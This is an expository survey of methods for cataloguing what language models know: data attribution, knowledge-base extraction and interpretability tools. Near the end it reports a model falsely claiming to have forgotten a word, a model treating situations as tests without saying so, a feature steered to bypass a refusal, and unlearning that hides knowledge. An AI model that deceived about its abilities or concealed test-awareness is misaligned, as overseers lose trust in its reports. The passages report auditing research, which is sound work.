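Studies of this kind mostly assumed that a high influence score identified relevant data. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain property. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

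| Property | Example | Share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had it, best method |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | Up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |
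| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 26% |

The scores were far better than chance, but an auditor could not rely on them to find every source. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns, because a search for "himself" finds the relevant text.

Facts were hard to isolate. The model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. A second model, trained after a filter removed the relevant sentences, failed on only 261 of those and still got about 400 right. Some of the 400 may have been lucky guesses, because the test was multiple choice, and the filter may have missed some sentences. For the 261 facts the second model failed on, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the scoring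 method favours very short texts.

Dai and colleagues retrained models to test whether sentences that lack a grammatical pattern still help a model learn it. For each of 15 patterns, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on the pattern always fell further than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on other patterns barely fell, so the deleted sentences were not just useful for English in general.

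In one example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in a sentence with a more complicated structure. For 14 of the 15 patterns, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern itself, and for the other pattern 34% did. An auditor who searched only for the pattern would therefore have missed most of them.

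This is the strongest evidence here that influence scores can identify real causes, at least for large groups of sentences, but it does not show that the score of any single sentence is accurate. The study required training 270 models and used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), even though the models were tiny. The same check would be too expensive for anyone to run on a model with a trillion weights.

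### Facts that exist nowhere else

Researchers can also know the true source of an answer by inventing the answer themselves. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on made-up facts. Some documents taught it that a new function always returns a certain value, and others taught it rules such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers, so an attribution method should rank them first.

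Most methods did badly, and they did worse when the same function appeared in more documents. TRAK found about 90% of the true sources when each function appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

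Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the standard calculation. One is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few carry the fact. The other is that the usual loss almost ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

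where the log-odds loss is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. At *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other, so a fact that the model has learned well nearly disappears from the score.

Both problems have simple fixes. In a test with 50 documents per fact and the imitations included, one basic method found 1% of the true sources. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised that share to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

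Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents for an existing benchmark of real facts and retrained the model. With the log-odds change, the loss of accuracy rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Counting only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so the right number of tokens to count probably depends on the data.

Coalson and colleagues' experiment on toxic language, which Matlin and colleagues discuss, also suggests that whole documents are often too coarse a unit. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced a small model's toxicity by at most 10%, while penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training made the model 4 to 10 times less toxic.

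### Sources of error

Some attribution methods follow the training run step by step instead of using only the final weights. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues compared the scores from such methods with the results of retraining with one example left out of one step. They sorted the errors into mismatches between the formula and the real training procedure, approximations in the calculation, and small hardware effects such as rounding.

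The worst mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Existing formulas were based on a simple rule, but most developers use AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects before and after Deng and colleagues corrected for the mismatch, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

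| Model | Learning rate | Simple rule assumed | AdamW taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Highest tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | Lowest tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Highest tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Lowest tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and with the number of steps left in training. Documents seen early in a long run should therefore be the hardest to trace.

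The results also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little on how to rank the training data. A writer seeking payment for contributing to an answer might therefore get a large share under one method and almost nothing under another.

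### Starting from an output

Even with better estimates, attribution could not list what a model has learned, because the formula requires a query, meaning an output that someone already wants to trace. A hospital that catches a model reciting a patient's address can try to trace where the address came from, but it cannot use attribution to discover an address that nobody has asked for. Matlin and colleagues add that a benchmark score reflects only one aspect of an ability, and that there is little ability to trace when a model does hardly better than chance.

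Someone could run the calculation in reverse, starting from a document to find what the model learned from it. The formula estimates how each document shifted the weights, but the estimate is a list of billions of unlabelled numbers. To find out what the shift does, someone has to choose outputs to test, which brings back availability bias.

The best reply is to trace something more general than an output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. If **v** is a direction that corresponds to a concept, and **a**(*x*) is the list of activations for the prompt *x*, the strength of the concept is

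f(*x*) = **v** · **a**(*x*)

The method replaces g(*q*) with the gradient of this strength, so it searches for training data that affects the concept and not just one wording.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. They ranked the training examples by their effect on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. This reduced malicious behaviour more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. For one answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions linked the answer to incidental topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

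A simpler version scores each training example by how strongly it activates the direction. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for influence functions. But it does not estimate how training on an example affects the model, and it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to math problems.

An auditor can use this approach to investigate a whole type of behaviour without collecting every way a model might express it, but still has to define the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's activity into many separate features, can find concepts that nobody thought of, and the auditor could trace each one. That would produce a list of sources for the features the autoencoder found, measured on the prompts the auditor chose.

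## The case for questioning the model systematically

Attribution starts from a model's output, and Simon Razniewski's research group at TU Dresden produces outputs in bulk. The group uses software to question a model about one subject, then about everything named in the answer, and so on, and stores the answers in a database that people can read and search. This method, called *knowledge materialization*, works even on models whose training data and weights are secret, because it only involves sending questions.

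*Epistemic Twins* (Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls such a database a model's epistemic twin, a readable approximation of the model's factual beliefs. The paper argues that standard tests and studies of a model's internals both find only what researchers already know to look for. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) reports the group's view that twins should eventually ship with models. It compares twins to model cards, the short documents in which many developers describe a model's intended uses and test results.

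### What a fixed test leaves out

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge something's frequency by how easily examples come to mind. The Dresden group refers to this work when it calls the limits of fixed tests "availability bias". A score of 90% on a test such as MMLU is little evidence of how a model would do on subjects the test's makers left out.

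Asking a model to describe its own knowledge is no substitute for questioning it systematically. For *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any. It also guessed that it knew more about Chinese subjects than Canadian ones. But a knowledge base (KB), or database of facts, built from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named 1,200,692 people and contained over three times as many Canadian subjects as Chinese ones.

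The same database contained things that few people would think to test. GPT-4.1 had apparently memorized the file names of images, and the database lists more than 37,000 for logos alone. The years 1753 and 1758 stood out among eighteenth-century dates. Carl Linnaeus published founding works on naming plants and animals in those years, and the model gives them as the dates when thousands of species were first described.

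### From Vannevar Bush to Kyoto

The first large run, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, began with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a machine for linking documents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software asks the model for every fact it has about the subject, in the form (subject, relation, object), for example (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for famous subjects and 5 or 10 for obscure ones. It asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
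2. The model sorts the objects into named things, such as MIT, and other values, such as dates.
3. Each new named thing joins a queue and becomes the subject of a later question.
4. At the end, software merges relations that mean the same, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and removes some duplicate subjects.

The questions reached MIT after one round, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. In early attempts without a good filter at the second step, the questions drifted into translations and remarks about language.

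Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about 5.8 million subjects in 27 hours and got facts about 2.9 million of them. They stopped after ten rounds, so they did not find out how many more subjects the model could have described. The group has since questioned two larger models.

| Database | Model | Statements | Subjects | Cost | Share found true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31%, and another 61% plausible |
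| GPTKB 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | Over $14,000 | 75%, and another 5.5% plausible |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 94.5%, and another 2.5% plausible |

The figures in the last column can't be compared fairly because the checks differed. For the first two databases, a Llama model compared a sample of statements with snippets from five search results, which could easily omit a true statement. For the third, a person checked 200 statements with web search. An automated check of another 1,000 gave a similar figure, 92.8%.

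The third database is also better at distinguishing subjects that share a name. The earlier ones identified subjects by name alone, so they could not separate Munich the city from *Munich* the film. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) gave each subject a short description and had a model compare every new mention with similar existing subjects. The database listed 30 eurozone members, compared with the 365 it would have listed using names alone, but the real number was 21.

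### Some runs never finish

Nobody has shown that a run on general knowledge ends on its own. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) therefore tried three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs ended within about three hours. The Babylon runs listed an average of 1,670 subjects and 11,700 statements before the model stopped producing anything new.

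Other models and languages gave mixed results. The table covers the Babylon runs, including later ones with GPTKB Studio, a public tool for running the procedure on a chosen topic.

| Model | Prompt language | Tests in 2025 | GPTKB Studio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | English, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Swedish, Arabic, Polish | Finished | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Italian, German, French | Unfinished after 96 hours | Not tested |
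| Llama 3.3 70B | English | Finished in about 1 hour | Finished in about 4.5 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B | German, Italian | Not tested | Finished in 2 to 3 hours |
| gpt-oss-120b | English | Finished in about 1 hour | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, Teuken 7B | English | Unfinished after 96 hours | Not tested |

In the unfinished Italian run, GPT-4.1-mini kept producing new names for things it had already listed, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million statements, most of them invented, and its subjects included Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken, a small European model, kept adding the same syllable to a king's name, producing "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu".

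GPTKB Studio compares new names with existing subjects, which should prevent some of these loops. But Llama 3.3 finished in German and Italian even when Giordano and colleagues switched the comparison off, so the earlier trouble with those languages probably came from GPT-4.1-mini. gpt-oss-120b hit the 6-hour limit with or without the comparison.

For its largest run, published in November 2026, GPTKB Studio questioned Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, about Germany, starting from Berlin. The run finished after 6.3 days with 29,423 subjects and 223,237 statements. Germany is a much broader topic than Babylon, but a run on all topics is harder to finish. Giordano and Razniewski point out that such a run could continue forever if the model kept inventing things on even one topic.

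### Two runs, two lists

A run that finishes has not necessarily found everything. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon run ten times with the same model, prompt and starting subject, and with the model's deliberate randomness switched off. The number of subjects was similar each time, but the lists differed. For each pair of runs, they calculated

similarity = (names in both lists) / (names in at least one list)

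If one list contains Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the other contains Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the similarity is 1/4. The average similarity was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the stock index. For two lists of equal length, 0.33 means that half the names on each list appear on the other in exactly the same wording.

Much of the difference between runs went beyond wording. Even when software counted names with very similar meanings as matches, only 58% of the Babylon names had a match in another run. A subject called the Celestial Bull appeared only twice in ten complete runs. One run produced 14 statements about Hammurabi, and another produced 40.

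Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Applied to these lists, the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many Babylonian subjects the model could name:

total ≈ 1,670 / 0.58 ≈ 2,900

On this estimate, one run finds a little over half of them. The estimate would be too high if the software missed some rewordings, and too low if famous subjects turn up in nearly every run while obscure ones rarely do. The second problem is certainly present, since the similarity was 0.51 for the best-documented quarter of the subjects but 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. The items a hospital or government would most want to find are probably among the least likely to turn up again in another run.

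Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs and keeping what recurs. This makes the result more stable, but it also removes rarely mentioned subjects, which an inventory would need to keep.

The results barely depended on the starting subject but varied greatly with the language. The Turkish run ended with 412 subjects and the Russian one with about 6,000. The subjects also varied between models. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles, starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared among the first 120,000 for all three models. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in knowledge, but a subject missing from one model's first 120,000 might have turned up later.

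### Facts left unsaid

Razniewski's group describes its databases as a lower bound on what a model knows. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper about the website that hosts their articles, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) write that "an omitted fact is not evidence the model lacks it". Such a database is therefore not an inventory in the sense used here.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing part could be large. Outside estimates put GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion weights, or 79 for each statement in the first database. Hu and colleagues infer from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies that a model could store a statement in as few as 4 weights. If both figures applied, the database would contain a twentieth of the statements the model had room for. But the model also uses its weights for language and skills, and facts from real text may take more space than the invented ones.

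In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) collected reference facts about 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia and the web, then asked 20 models to state everything they knew about a sample of 500. No model stated more than 35% of the reference facts. The models may never have learned some of the missing facts, so the result doesn't show how much of what they knew they left out.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that models leave out some of what they have learned. At its lowest reasoning-effort setting, it stated 17.2% of the reference facts and gave empty answers for 90 of the 500 subjects. At the highest setting, with the same weights, it stated 30.6% and gave 15 empty answers. Extra reasoning may have helped the model work out a few facts, but much of the difference came from its greater tendency to answer. Effort made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

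GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, such as places or events. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it withhold information about people. If so, its epistemic twin would be least complete on people, the subject that matters most to a hospital.

Ghosh and colleagues looked for sensitive data in the GPT-4.1 database and found almost none. Of the 1.2 million people in it, two had a phone number listed, one had an email address and none had a postal address. They warn that this does not guarantee privacy, because they did not try to force the model to reveal such data. The model could have learned a patient's address and still never include it in an answer to a general question about the patient.

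Some facts linking two people or things come up only when the model is asked about a particular one of them. GPT-4.1 often named one person as another's spouse without listing the marriage under the spouse's own name. When Ghosh and colleagues asked it directly about 100 of these missing entries, it gave the expected name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a false answer the rest of the time.

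### Entries that are not knowledge

Databases of this kind also contain made-up facts. *Beyond Questions* tested three models with questions about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The correct answer was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Claims that the model invents are hard to remove because many true ones are equally hard to check. Saeed and Razniewski took GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia also covers and checked their claims against Wikipedia. It supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The unsettled share rose from 4% for articles one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43% for those six links away. These claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible inventions, and the researchers acknowledge that they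 cannot tell which from the evidence.

The database can still be useful to an auditor if some entries are false. If a model consistently makes the same false claim about a real person, that person has reason to want it on the list. But a claim that the model made up in one run and would not repeat in another doesn't reflect a lasting belief.

### Answers that a model ranks second

A model can also hold an answer it doesn't give, even when asked directly. Users normally see only the token the software picks, not the probabilities of the alternatives. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the capital of Washington state. It answered "Seattle", but it also gave a high probability to "Olympia", the correct answer.

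Tao and colleagues then counted how often the right answer was among a model's most probable tokens. On questions about general facts, Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among the top five 57.9% of the time. These figures may overstate what the model had learned, because a token counted as correct if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, and some matches could be accidental.

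A second experiment avoids part of this problem by examining the models' actual answers. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure". When Tao and colleagues blocked that reply, Llama-3-70B's share of correct answers to questions about well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but at least some reflected knowledge that the "unsure" option had hidden. The GPTKB prompt may hide knowledge in the same way, since it includes an instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects.

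*Inside-out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) also found that models can encode facts internally that do not appear in their answers. Giordano and Razniewski cite this finding as a limitation of their own method, which captures only what a model writes.

### From facts to skills

A database of triples can record that Python is a programming language, but not whether the model can find the error in a Python program. Hu and colleagues say that their method captures encyclopedic facts and leaves out knowledge of language and procedures. The GPT-4.1 database is also skewed towards the humanities and arts, which made up 84% of a random sample of 1,000 subjects, while science made up 0.2%. One likely reason is that the method asks about named things, and people, films and villages have names more often than laboratory techniques do. A government looking for knowledge about nerve agents would probably find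 few relevant entries.

*Automated capability discovery* is an attempt to extend open-ended questioning to skills. One model invents tasks, another attempts them, and software or a third model scores the attempts. The first model then uses the results to invent more tasks, such as harder versions of the ones the second model solved. This can produce far more tasks than a team of people could write, including combinations of skills that people would be unlikely to try, like solving a logic puzzle in rhyming Basque.

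But the GPTKB procedure relies on links from one subject to the next, and tasks don't have such links. When a fact about Vannevar Bush mentions MIT, MIT becomes the next subject. Solving a logic puzzle doesn't reveal which skill to test next, so the choice depends on what the inventing model suggests. Its suggestions also have an availability bias, and it may keep returning to familiar kinds of exercise, just as GPT-5 kept writing easy questions for Li.

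Skills are also harder to score. Lean can check a mathematical proof, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works, but testing a design for a new molecule may take a laboratory. If no reliable check exists, the list will include skills that the model only appears to have.

A correct solution proves that the model can do that task, so the method can add reliable entries to a list. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a survey of thousands of skills can allow only a little time for each. A survey with a limit of ten minutes per task would have recorded PSI's proof as a failure.

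## The case for reading the model's internals

A model that fails a test or withholds an answer may still have the knowledge in its weights. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how models work inside, want to look for it there. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explained in 2021 that they were motivated by how people keep discovering new abilities in large models years after training (quoted by the forum writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The Anthropic researchers hoped to work out a model's computations in detail, much as a programmer reconstructs the source code of a finished program.

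Most methods start with the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text, rather than with the weights, because researchers know which text produced a given set of activations.

### Probes

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. To build one for nerve agents, a researcher collects passages that discuss them and passages that don't, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations **a** at one layer. Software finds a direction **v** for which **v** · **a** is high for the first set and low for the second. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information about the subject, though the model may not use it.

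Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate. But each probe needs examples of its own concept, so anyone using probes to catalogue what a model has learned would have to list the concepts before looking for them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* finds thousands or millions of directions in a model's activations at once, and nobody has to decide beforehand what they mean. The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction. It also assumes that a model can represent far more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, because directions that are nearly at right angles barely interfere with each other. Researchers call this *superposition*.

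The autoencoder is a small network that computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each of its features and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **a** + *c*ᵢ)

**â** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Here **e**ᵢ and *c*ᵢ determine when feature *i* switches on, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and **b** is a constant. Training adjusts all of them to reduce

loss = |**a** − **â**|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ |**d**ᵢ|

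The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and there are three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" with (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" with (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild the activations exactly at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third does so alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single, more specific feature.

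A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, software collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and a language model reads them and writes a description. To check the description, a language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages.

### A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and the production of biological weapons. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Features also affected behaviour. When the researchers strengthened one for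 scam emails, the model wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write.

To test how complete their feature dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues took sets of known items, such as the boroughs of London. They gave Sonnet a prompt naming each item and had it describe the five most active features. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the item. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

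Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the data. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. The last column below gives the approximate frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature. "Live" features are those that switched on at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

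| Features in dictionary | Live features | Features for San Francisco | Even chance if a concept occurs once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 3 million | 2 | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 11 | 12 million tokens |

Templeton and colleagues inferred that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the same rule, including a patient's name that occurs ten times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 trillion features, more than the number of weights in Microsoft's model. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

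It is also unclear whether the features found depend on Sonnet's training data or the autoencoders'. The two datasets were similar, so the experiment could not separate their effects. If the autoencoder's data matters, an auditor could find more chemistry features by training the autoencoder on chemistry texts, but would have to choose the subject in advance.

The San Francisco column also shows that the number of entries depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, which is another difficulty, because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. Some of the new entries were not splits, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among similar features in the smallest.

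At ten seconds per label, 17 people working full-time could read all 12 million labels in such a dictionary in a year. But Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that finding them all with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

### The unexplained remainder

The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (Bushnaq, 2024), replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed, but replied that the equivalent computing power is hard to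 estimate accurately. For an inventory, the unexplained variation is a serious problem whatever its exact size, because nobody knows which concepts it contains.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. The features did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by another group, describes a similar experience across several tasks. SAEs looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong, simpler method to compare them with.

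These results are weaker evidence against using a dictionary to list concepts than against using one to detect them. Probes do well when somebody has already named a concept and collected examples of it, whereas a dictionary is supposed to find concepts that nobody has named. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the few examples they had used to find particular features, and they could not interpret any of the resulting directions. Still, dictionaries keep losing to simpler methods on tasks with known answers, so there is little reason to trust them where the answers are unknown.

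### Back to individual neurons

An autoencoder is a second model with errors of its own, and in 2026 several groups argued that researchers could do without one. A *neuron* in a language model computes a single number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activations. Many researchers had given up on neurons because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of both and found autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons.

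In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons make sense. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

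Cammarata thinks much of the apparent confusion arises because neurons come to respond to related text during training. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as a single function.

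Other studies support parts of this view:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes this a fairly easy test.
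- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

A model has a fixed number of neurons, so they can all be listed, an advantage over a dictionary of unknown length. But the result would not be a list of facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron for rivers and one for Germany could contribute to hundreds of facts, and a reader could not tell from their labels which of those facts the model has right.

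Larger models also use more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean examining many more neurons in the larger model, even if every neuron had a clear label.

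### Activations in plain language

Newer methods produce sentences instead of lists of features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes early versions, in which researchers trained models to answer questions about activations in cases where the original text supplied the correct answer. There is no such source of correct answers for most of what a model computes.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first turned an activation into a written description, and the second tried to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewarded accurate rebuilding. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative with training, and they included things the input text only implied, such as a user's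 occupation.

The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, so an invented detail may not lower the reward if the second copy can still rebuild the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that training doesn't reduce the rate at which the descriptions make false claims about the text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen then trained the descriptions to fit a range of possible activations instead, which curbed the growth in unsupported details while keeping most of the benefit.

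The *J-lens*, another Anthropic method, picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones that never reach its output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a much larger volume of automatic processing underlies these concepts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Even a perfect J-lens would miss anything the model uses but isn't ready to put into words.

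### Finding what a model conceals

Reading a model's internals should have the clearest advantage over asking questions when the model conceals what it knows. In a simple test, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, although it can't delete anything from a conversation. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They tested only one prompt, and they already knew the word.

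Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the misbehaving model's training data.

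In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tool's descriptions could bring out hidden knowledge, reveal that a hint had misled a model, and catch a fabrication the model hadn't disclosed. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but extended training lowered some of them. Letting the tool read several layers and positions at once was one change that improved the results.

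Concealment can also be accidental. *Unlearning* methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Someone who catalogued a model's knowledge only by asking it questions could have recorded the hidden knowledge as gone.

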